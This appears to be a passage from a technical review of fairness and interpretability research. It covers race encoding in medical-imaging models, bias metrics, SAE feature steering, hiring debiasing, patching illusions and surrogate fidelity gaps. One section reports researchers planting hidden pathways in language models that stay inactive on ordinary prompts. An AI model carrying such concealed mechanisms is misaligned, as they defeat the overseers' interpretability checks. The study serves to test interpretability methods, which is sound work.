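Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out how the models predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference to the models' performance. The models usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole, and some could still predict race from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

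The result may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately. The models also did not generalize well to other institutions. The paper's experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out several such characteristics for X-rays, but they could not identify what their models relied on.

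Gichoya and colleagues also found that they could recover race from the representations of a model trained only to detect disease. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, that such classifiers more often missed illness in under-served groups across several large datasets. Gichoya and colleagues concluded from the two findings that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups.

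That conclusion goes beyond their experiments, which measured how well models recognise race. As they acknowledge, the experiments established no new gaps in performance. A model can encode race and perform unequally across racial groups without the encoding causing the unequal performance.

Glocker and colleagues examined this step using the same two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. One of their models' tasks was to identify X-rays with no abnormality. The researchers set the cut-off so that, overall, the model wrongly classified 20% of abnormal X-rays as healthy. For Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR.

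Black patients in these collections were also younger on average and had different rates of some diseases. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test X-rays to balance the racial groups and match them for age and disease. The error rate for Black patients fell to 20% in CheXpert and 21% in MIMIC-CXR. The original gaps had barely changed when models were trained on one collection and tested on the other, which also suggests that the gaps came largely from the mix of patients in the test data.

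But resampling did not close the gap for fluid around the lungs. In CheXpert, the model originally detected it in 71% of the X-rays of Black patients that showed it, compared with 77% for White patients, and after resampling the figures were 72% and 78%. The study therefore explains the first gap fairly well but not this one. It also does not show that the first gap was harmless, because at a hospital whose patients resembled the original test set, the model would still wrongly label a larger share of Black patients than White patients as healthy.

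### Does encoding lead to unequal performance?

Later studies disagree about this. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* takes the stronger view. It reports significant information about age, race and sex in the representations of models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images, under a heading with the claim that encoding "leads to fairness gaps". *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring how strongly a model encodes an attribute and correlating this with how unfairly the model performs. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a chest X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 X-rays and finds that the model encodes demographic information beyond human levels.

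The most direct evidence against a simple link comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They ran 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients through several existing image models without retraining the models, and trained a probe to recover each attribute. They then removed the part of the representation that was linearly related to the attribute (for sex, the difference between the averages for women and men), trained a new diagnostic classifier, and measured how much worse it did. The table gives averages over six models, and the last column also averages over ten X-ray findings.

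| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Loss in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The model representations encoded sex most strongly, but removing information about sex made almost no difference to diagnosis, while removing information about heart failure harmed it most. An attribute's association with the finding in patients' records predicted this harm better than how strongly it was encoded, and accounted for about half of the variation. Age was both easy to recover and useful for diagnosis, because conditions such as an enlarged heart become more common with age.

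Across nine models, diagnostic AUC differed by an average of 0.069 between the best and worst of four racial groups. In the six models where the researchers removed race, this barely changed the gap, from 0.071 to 0.070. They suggest the gap reflects differences in how often each group had each finding, plus chance variation in the smaller groups. Averaged over all findings, the models performed similarly for all four groups, with AUCs between 0.752 and 0.767.

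These results are limited evidence about whether a model uses the information it encodes. A small neural network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91 after the removal, so a more complex classifier would still have plenty of information to use. The researchers also retrained the classifier each time, so a tiny loss in performance shows that the new classifier can do without the removed information, but doesn't prove that the original one didn't use it. The main data came from one hospital with many emergency and intensive-care patients.

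In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) describe a case where encoding probably does matter. They trained classifiers to identify which group a patient belonged to, using eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in eye images to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabeled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy in the training data, and trained disease models on it.

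The false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy where the groups were hard to tell apart (AUC below 0.9). The models could learn what illness looks like from the other group and apply it to everyone. As the groups became easier to separate, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy, because a model that recognises a group can learn a separate rule for it, including the errors in its labels. The combinations also differed in other ways, but the pattern matches the researchers' theoretical prediction.

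This helps explain the disagreement. If doctors have historically missed a disease in one group, the labels contain that error, and a model that can identify the group is better able to reproduce it. If the labels are equally accurate for every group, the same encoding may do no harm. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases with a probe, because they differ in the labels.

Developers commonly try to make models fair by deleting race or sex from the models' representations, but this approach has limits. Jones and Glocker show that if the test data share the training data's biases, deleting information the model would otherwise have used always reduces its accuracy. A developer who expects deletion to help is assuming that the bias in the training data will be absent where the model is used.

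### Why simple features stand out

Kim and colleagues found attributes that were strongly encoded but hardly used. An attribute can also be weakly encoded but heavily used, which is easier to overlook. *Representation biases* discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer depended on a simple feature that the network could calculate by adding up weighted inputs, and the other on a complex feature that it could not calculate that way. The network learnt to answer both questions perfectly on new inputs, and it used its last layer in a similar way for both.

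In the representation just before that layer, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variation and the complex one about 5%. Even the neurons that carried information about the complex feature usually responded more to the simple one. A researcher who looked for the main patterns in this representation would see the simple feature clearly and might miss the complex one, although half of the network's answers depended on it.

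The paper gives two main reasons. One is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the representation. When the researchers trained the network on the complex feature first, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear. The other is that a network can calculate a complex feature in several ways and tends to mix them, which spreads the feature thinly over many directions. Features that are more common in the training data also take up more of the representation.

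Gender is often a simple feature in text, since a single pronoun can reveal it. Suppose a hiring model marks down women who apply for mostly male jobs and men who apply for mostly female jobs. Neither gender nor job type alone determines the penalty, so the model has to compute a combination of the two, a standard example of a complex feature. An auditor might immediately find gender in the model's representation, see that women and men get the same average score, and conclude that the model encodes gender but doesn't discriminate. The part of the representation that drives the discrimination could be too weak for her to notice.

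Steering and other causal tests only partly solve this problem. An auditor can test only the features she has already found, and the usual ways of finding them favour simple ones. *Representation biases* adds that a strong change to one feature can hide the effects of others, making it look like the only cause when it is one of several. The paper recommends describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, since behaviour that the known features do not explain is a sign that something is missing. The experiment used a small network and artificial data, but the paper reports similar imbalances in other types of network, including the type used in language models.

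### Do internal scores predict harm in use?

If a model can encode gender or race without using it, a bias score calculated from the model's representations may not predict how the model treats people. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this with word embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They measured bias in the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test, which had linked male names with career words. They then used embeddings in two applications, one that works out whom a pronoun refers to and one that detects hate speech.

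In the sentence "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a biased program may choose the nurse. A biased hate speech detector might miss more abuse of women than of men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made the embeddings more or less biased step by step, retrained the applications each time, and checked whether the internal score and the application's bias changed together. They did this for hundreds of models, in English and Spanish.

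The researchers found no consistent relationship between the two measures. For pronouns, the measures were moderately correlated when the embeddings came from word2vec, but not when they came from a similar program, fastText. For hate speech, most conditions showed no correlation, and some showed a negative one. Results differed even for the unmodified embeddings. With fastText, when the English program flagged a post as hate speech against men, it was correct 10 percentage points more often than when it flagged one as hate speech against women. With word2vec, it was correct 4 points more often for posts flagged as hate speech against women. The researchers advised developers to test applications directly.

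Some of the mismatch arose because the internal score and the application's test used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison but took the words for the internal score from the application's own test. The correlation rose to moderate or high for pronouns, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even so, the paper warns against replacing the pronoun test with the internal score, which might underestimate the bias.

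*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal score that had correlated strongly with several measures of bias in language models' behaviour. The original experiment had calculated both the score and the bias measures on the same dataset. When the researchers calculated the score on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the model's biased behaviour.

An internal score therefore seems to work best when researchers tailor it closely to one application. But by then they have chosen the application and collected suitable test data, so they could usually test the application directly. Hai and Li suggest that internal scores also match applications poorly because internal tests usually use texts that all mention the attribute, while most texts in real use may not.

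The evidence from newer language models is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier work found weak or negligible correlations between bias in a model and bias in its task performance when developers fine-tune the model for a task, and stronger ones when they give it instructions instead. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies may have hidden a real link by measuring the two kinds of bias differently. It uses the same measure for both and finds that a model's biases carry over to the tasks it performs under instructions. Using the same measure removes one source of mismatch, but it also makes a correlation easier to find.

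*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) separately measured what models associate with a name and how the name affects their decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 points among possible levels of social status for each surname. They then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, using profiles that were identical except for the name.

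Seven of the eight models clearly gave elite surnames more high-status points than common ones. The difference was largest for Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 62 points, yet it scored applicants with elite and common names practically the same. Five models stayed within the limit Abdullah X had set in advance for "practically the same", and the other three showed at most a small advantage for elite names. Across the eight models, the correlation between associating elite names with high status and favouring applicants with those names was 0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

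The finding about Gemini is more informative than the correlation. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Hardly any model favoured elite names, so there was little favouritism for the associations to predict. The associations also came from the models' answers, not from probes of their representations, so the study tests whether associations in a model's answers are linked to how it acts, but leaves untested whether the same is true of what it encodes.

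The study's decisions may also have been too easy, because the applicants' profiles gave the models clear evidence to judge. Karvonen and Marks found that models which seemed fair in simple hiring tests treated groups differently once the prompts included realistic details about the company. Someone who plans to use one of these eight models to select real applicants would still need to test it on the prompts and applications it will receive.

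## Whether a feature does what its label says

Neither a successful probe nor a label written from examples that activate a feature shows how the feature affects the model's output. Researchers usually try to test this by steering, which means turning the feature up or down. If a feature labelled "gender bias" controls how a model treats gender, steering it should change the model's answers about gender and leave most other answers alone.

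### Steering step by step

The researcher runs a text through the model up to a chosen layer, adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations there, and lets the remaining layers finish the job. If h stands for the activations, d for the feature's direction and k for the steering factor, the new activations are

h′ = h + k·d

Suppose h is (1, 2) and d is (0.8, 0.6). Adding d to h with a factor of 5 gives (5, 5), a factor of −5 gives (−3, −1), and a factor of 0 leaves h unchanged. She repeats this for many questions and several factors, then compares the answers with the answers at a factor of 0.

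Researchers commonly intervene on a feature in two ways. Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value, often several times the highest value it normally reaches. Ablation sets the activation to zero to test how the model behaves without the feature.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) clamped the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Memorable demonstrations like this don't show how often steering works or what else it changes.

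### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Five months later, Anthropic tried to answer those questions quantitatively. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered the same model with 29 features related to social bias and politics. Scores on a general knowledge test held up for steering factors between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply beyond that, so the researchers measured bias only within this range. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of social bias, and a second set of questions about abortion and immigration.

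| Feature raised from −5 to 5 | What they measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |

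Strengthening the "gender bias awareness" feature did not make the model less biased, although the label would probably lead readers to expect that. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example that helps explain why. The researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, well outside the usable range, it wrote about primary school teachers instead of the nurse. The feature seems to make gender more prominent, and Anthropic suggests that the test may score this emphasis as bias.

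The comparison between the pro-life and immigration features also looks odd, but less so given the immigration feature's full description. According to Durmus and colleagues, it responds to the idea of immigrants taking jobs from native workers. That is only one argument about immigration, so there was little reason to expect the feature to control the model's answers on the whole subject.

Side effects on other topics also occurred without any steering. When Durmus and colleagues simply told Claude in words that it generally opposed abortion, it chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% when they told it that it generally supported abortion rights. The model has probably learnt that these opinions tend to go together. Steering one would then shift the other even if both labels were accurate, so a side effect isn't always a sign of a bad label. (Instructions were not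 fully predictable either. Claude gave fewer anti-abortion answers when told to oppose abortion "strongly" than when told to oppose it "generally".)

The study also found that raising either a "neutrality and impartiality" feature or a "multiple perspectives" feature tended to lower bias scores on all nine of BBQ's dimensions. At a factor of 5, the "multiple perspectives" feature cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7% without reducing Claude's accuracy. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly.

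That accuracy check matters because a bias score can fall for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning. Steering suppressed the stereotyped outputs as intended before fine-tuning, but afterwards it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. An overall score did not show this change.

The study tested just 29 of the SAE's roughly 34 million features, and multiple-choice tests measure only part of a chatbot's behavior. The researchers also steered the model both while it processed the question and while it answered, so some of the changes may reflect a different interpretation of the question.

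### Why a feature's effect can differ from its label

An SAE has one set of weights that determines when a feature activates and another that gives the feature's direction. The label is based on the first set, because the explainer sees only texts that activate the feature, while steering uses the second. Nothing guarantees that the two sets match, and the effect of steering also depends on how later layers use the changed activations.

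In the toy example above, suppose the feature activates only when the first number is high, which happens in texts about gender. The later layers use the second number to answer questions about age. Steering by a factor of 5 adds 4 to the first number and 3 to the second, so it changes the answers about age, even though no text about age activated the feature.

A label such as "gender bias" identifies a feature's topic but not its effect on the model's output. Texts on that topic include both stereotypes and complaints about stereotypes, and an explainer could reasonably give the same label to a feature that promotes either.

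Strong activation is also a poor guide to influence. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ablated features to measure their effect on the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows how someone starting with the most active features could spend most of their time on ones that hardly affected the answer.

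### What the mere existence of a feature shows

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude for racism, slurs, deception and seeking power, but warned readers "not to read too much into the mere existence of such features". The finding could easily be misreported as showing that Claude is racist and deceitful. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and a model with no representation of racism would struggle to recognise and refuse a racist request.

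Steering a model with a feature doesn't necessarily show what the feature does in normal use. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that when a feature for hatred and slurs was clamped to 20 times its highest observed activation, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The paper adds that this doesn't mean Claude would say such things in normal use, since the clamping forced it to do something its training had taught it to resist. To accuse the model of prejudice, an auditor would need to know when the feature activates in ordinary conversations and what effect it has there.

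### The coffee feature and the coffin

Outsiders can't steer Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic has not released its weights. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt therefore tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer.

The basic method worked. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but completed it with coffee when the feature was turned up.

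Other features did not match their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". The steering matched the activations, but the label was wrong, because the feature responds to the letters "coff". A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" likewise activated on, and controlled, the word "exposure" in a passage about photography.

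Some failures are harder to explain. Turning up a tennis feature by 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it chose tennis only at 2. A feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every reported strength. Another coffee feature produced coffee at a factor of 5 but tea at 6.

Ronge and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's usable range does not show whether a feature works as labelled. A high score on a knowledge test shows that steering has not damaged the model, but a feature that did nothing would pass just as easily. Anthropic's bias tests do measure whether features work as labelled, but only for the features and topics Anthropic chose.

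The replication gives only examples, so it doesn't show what share of features fail to do what their labels say. The soccer result comes from a single continuation at each steering strength, and since the model picks its words partly at random, even a meaningless intervention might have changed the sport. Llama's SAEs were also about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, which could make their features cruder. Ronge and colleagues anticipate such objections and argue that even a few failures this easy to find are worrying if anyone plans to rely on steering for safety. That seems fair whenever someone picks a feature by its label and trusts it without further tests.

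They recommend that researchers focus less on what a feature represents and more on what happens when they change it, much as regulators approve a drug based on evidence of its effects in patients, even if nobody fully understands how it works.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

The hiring study by Karvonen and Marks largely follows that advice, and it is the best evidence here that interpretability can make a model fairer. They took real CVs from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest Black or white, male or female candidates, and asked models whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. These instructions worked on simple prompts but not on realistic ones. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, adding a description of Meta's culture from its careers page raised the gap between Black and white candidates from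 2% to 11%.

They then neutralised the race and gender directions. If u is a direction scaled to length 1 and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the new activations are

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

In the warehouse example with matched licences, u is (1, 0, 0) and b is 1. Every CV's first value becomes 1 and the others, including the licence, stay the same, so (1.8, 3, 0.5) becomes (1, 3, 0.5). Karvonen and Marks made this change for every token at every layer, and the remaining gaps were typically under 1%.

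The researchers had calculated the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the method was not fitted to the CVs it was tested on. It also worked when the names gave no clue to race, where the usual remedy of blanking out names would not have helped. In one test, the only clue was membership of an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and neutralising the same directions mostly removed the preference.

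The models' explanations did not mention race or gender, even for the 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Reading the explanations would therefore not reveal the bias.

The method lowered scores on a general knowledge test modestly but unevenly, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In early trials, setting the race and gender components to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, so seemingly minor details can determine whether the method is usable.

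The tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts typically lacked the detailed job descriptions a real recruiter would use. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have. But its success doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what a feature means, because Karvonen and Marks chose the groups in advance and measured the decisions.

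### Race in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, had more mixed results with SAE features. They used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and hospital discharge notes for Black and white patients, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. They trained a probe on the SAE features to find the one that best predicted a patient's race, and in both models it was a feature for references to African Americans.

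On the hospital notes, that feature activated on "Black" and "African American", and on some conditions that are more common among Black patients. It also activated on cocaine use, imprisonment, gunshot wounds and a fight with the police. The feature's ordinary label would not have revealed this. The researchers found that general labels could be very wrong for medical text. For example, a feature labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" activated on replacement heart valves.

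They then turned up the feature while asking the models whether the patient in each of 500 hospital-stay summaries might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. As in the hiring study, race never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations.

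Ahsan and Wallace chose a steering strength that produced many "yes" answers on a separate sample while the text still read naturally, which favours large effects. It is also doubtful that the experiment changes only the patient's race, as they describe it, because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and imprisonment, so turning it up may suggest violence directly. The experiment is good evidence that the models link Black identity with violence, but it does not show that writing "African American" in a real patient's notes would raise the predicted risk by anything like 51 points.

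In the second half of the study, the researchers tested whether switching the feature off would reduce bias. In a simple task, they had the models write short descriptions of imaginary patients with a given condition and counted how many of the patients were Black.

| Condition (model) | No change | Told to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
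| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature clearly lowered the figure more than the instruction did here. But a lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, since the last two conditions really are more common among Black women.

The advantage disappeared on more realistic tasks. The researchers gave the models patient histories that were identical except for the stated race, and asked about the risk of a condition or the need for pain medication. This time they switched off seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The racial gap did not change in three of the five tests and shrank only slightly in the other two. Simply instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap significantly in four tests, though it overcorrected in the test on cocaine.

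In the hiring study, changing the activations worked where instructions failed, and the hospital study found nearly the opposite. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more spread out and more entangled with medical concepts in realistic notes, so a handful of features can't capture it. The methods also differed. Karvonen and Marks adjusted a whole direction at every layer, whereas Ahsan and Wallace switched off selected features at one layer, and extending this to five layers didn't help. Running both methods on the same task would be the obvious way to find out which difference matters, but neither study did this.

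### Can an intervention mislead?

All of these experiments assume that a model normally uses a direction if changing that direction changes the output as expected. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this assumption can be false, and they illustrate the problem with a network small enough to work out by hand.

The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x). It ignores the first and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and the obvious explanation is that it comes from the third number.

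A researcher can test this with patching, which is related to steering but copies part of the activations from one input into another. For example, she can patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 and check whether the output becomes 5.

| What she does | The three numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Nothing, input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Copies the third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
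| Copies along an equal mix of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch in the last row works even though the network ignores the first number and the second is always zero in normal use. It works because the first number differs between the two inputs, and copying along the mixed direction puts half of that difference into the second number, which the network responds to when it changes. Makelov and colleagues call this apparent success an interpretability illusion.

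They report the same thing in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands milk to somebody. The right answer was "Mary". Patching one direction within a layer, found by a computer search, cut the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Yet patching all of that layer's activations did not weaken the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction elsewhere in the model passed the same check easily, so they do not reject patching in general.

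Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the toy network, the third number is the supposedly genuine carrier, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). Part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 is zero. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would classify this direction as an illusion too. They conclude that such cases reflect how networks ordinarily spread information over many numbers.

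Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to each answer, so a part that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues had searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that a search fitted to one pair will find a direction that works for that pair but probably not for others.

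The reply rebuts the test but does not resolve the underlying worry. In the toy network the first and third numbers are always equal, so no input could produce (3, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 5). Each patch puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour there is uncertain evidence of how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that interventions on real models commonly move activations outside their natural range. This happened with SAEs, directions made from averages, and directions found by search. (One of the researchers, Christopher Potts, had also signed the reply.) They consider the shift harmless when later layers ignore it, and harmful when it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Which case applies depends partly on the claim being made, because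 changing a direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't use that direction to decide.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can tell when a patch works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, designed to stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When they searched for a direction that would switch the pronoun, in models where the pathways were relatively easy to detect, 81% to 100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathway. Measuring how far a patch had moved the activations from their natural range did not help identify these patches, and on the pronoun task two common distance measures did worse than guessing.

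They found much less to worry about in models they had not tampered with. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on unusual activity in later layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figure reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only when they prevented the search from using the genuine direction. These figures could be too low because their detector is less able to detect pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range.

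In hiring, how much this matters depends on what someone wants to claim. A firm that wants equal interview rates can measure them, and a fix that works through an unusual pathway still works, at least on the kinds of CV the firm has tested. An auditor who writes that a model discriminates using its gender direction is making a claim about how the model normally works, and closing the gap in interview rates by changing that direction doesn't prove it. This problem is probably smaller for Karvonen and Marks than for most researchers, because they moved activations to a point between two real groups instead of multiplying a feature tenfold, and they did not search for the direction that gave the best result.

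## Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Most of the methods described so far need access to a model's activations. Banks and hospitals often explain their models without using activations, by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one and then interpreting the simple one. These surrogate explanations can be accurate for most people but inaccurate for one group, whose members then get wrong reasons for decisions about them.

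### Imitating a complex model with a simple one

A global surrogate imitates the complex model across a whole dataset. It might be a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions, or a generalized additive model (GAM), which computes a separate score for each input, such as income or age, and adds the scores.

A local surrogate approximates the model only around one case. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a widely used method for building one. To explain why a model rejected an applicant, LIME makes perhaps 1,000 altered copies of her application and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the model's outputs, counting the copies most like the original more heavily, and gives the weights in that sum as the explanation.

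SHAP, another popular method, averages each input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. These averages add up to the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction. If the average loan applicant has a 60% chance of approval and one applicant has a 30% chance, SHAP might attribute −25 percentage points to the length of her loan, −10 to her bank balance and +5 to her credit history.

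### How an average hides a badly explained group

A surrogate's fidelity is how well it matches the original model. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which both give the same answer. A fidelity gap is a difference in fidelity between groups.

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants with a long credit history if they earn enough, but judges those with a short history by whether they have paid their rent on time. Most applicants under 25 have a short history. An analyst fits the surrogate "approve anyone who earns over £30,000" and compares the surrogate's answers with the model's.

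| Age group | Applicants | Matching answers | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and over | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Under 25 | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 946 | 94.6% |

The surrogate disagrees with the model on more than a third of the younger applicants, even though its average fidelity is very high. Its fidelity for this group is 34 percentage points lower than for the older group and 30.6 points below the average.

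Even 64% probably overstates how well the surrogate explains the model, because fidelity measures only whether their answers match, not why the models gave them. If a young applicant has a low income and has missed rent payments, both models reject her. This counts as a match, even though the surrogate rejects her because of her income and the original model because of the missed payments.

The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose the model approves 50 of the 100 younger applicants. If all 36 of the surrogate's errors are wrong rejections, it approves only 14, and the model looks much harsher on young people than it is. If 18 are wrong rejections and 18 are wrong approvals, the surrogate still approves 50. An auditor who compares approval rates would reach the right conclusion, although 36 people would have bad explanations. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan,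 Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that, in general, a surrogate misstates the difference in approval rates between two groups by exactly the difference in its average error between the groups, with wrong approvals counted as +1 and wrong rejections as −1.

### Fidelity gaps in four datasets

Balagopalan's team did the founding study of fidelity gaps. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four public datasets, without giving either model people's sex or race. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP, GAMs and decision trees. The table shows the average fidelity gap between groups, in percentage points.

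| Dataset: prediction (groups compared) | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | GAM, neural network | Tree, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income over $50,000 (sex) | 2.4 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| LSAC: passing the bar exam (five racial groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| MIMIC: death in intensive care (sex) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Recidivism: reoffending (race) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

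Most of the gaps are small, but a few are very large. When LIME was used to explain the neural network, fidelity for the worst-explained racial group in the bar exam data was 21.4 points below the average. LIME did better on the logistic regression, probably because its explanations are weighted sums, which can closely match a model that is also built on a weighted sum.

The worst-explained group isn't always a minority. In the Adult data, fidelity for the worse-explained sex was 20.6 points below fidelity for the other sex, but only 6.9 points below the average. The average is that close to the lower figure only if the worse-explained sex makes up about two thirds of the people, so it must be men.

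The size of the gap also depends on the measure. For the same LIME explanations of the Adult neural network, the gap was 20.6 points for matching answers, 3.0 points for AUC, and 0.8 points for average error. By the rule about approval rates, an auditor using these explanations would have gotten a nearly correct picture of how the model treated men and women overall, even though the explanations matched the model's answers much less often for men than for women.

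SHAP showed no gap in accuracy between groups when it used every input, because its contributions are defined to add up to the model's prediction. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

### Attempts to close the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by changing how they trained the surrogates. For LIME, they used robust training, which fits the surrogate, finds the cases it gets wrong, and refits it with extra weight on those cases. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but not on the fourth, the recidivism data, and gaps of 1 to 2 points often remained. For decision trees, they balanced the data by repeating cases from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This mostly didn't help, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression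 on the intensive-care data.

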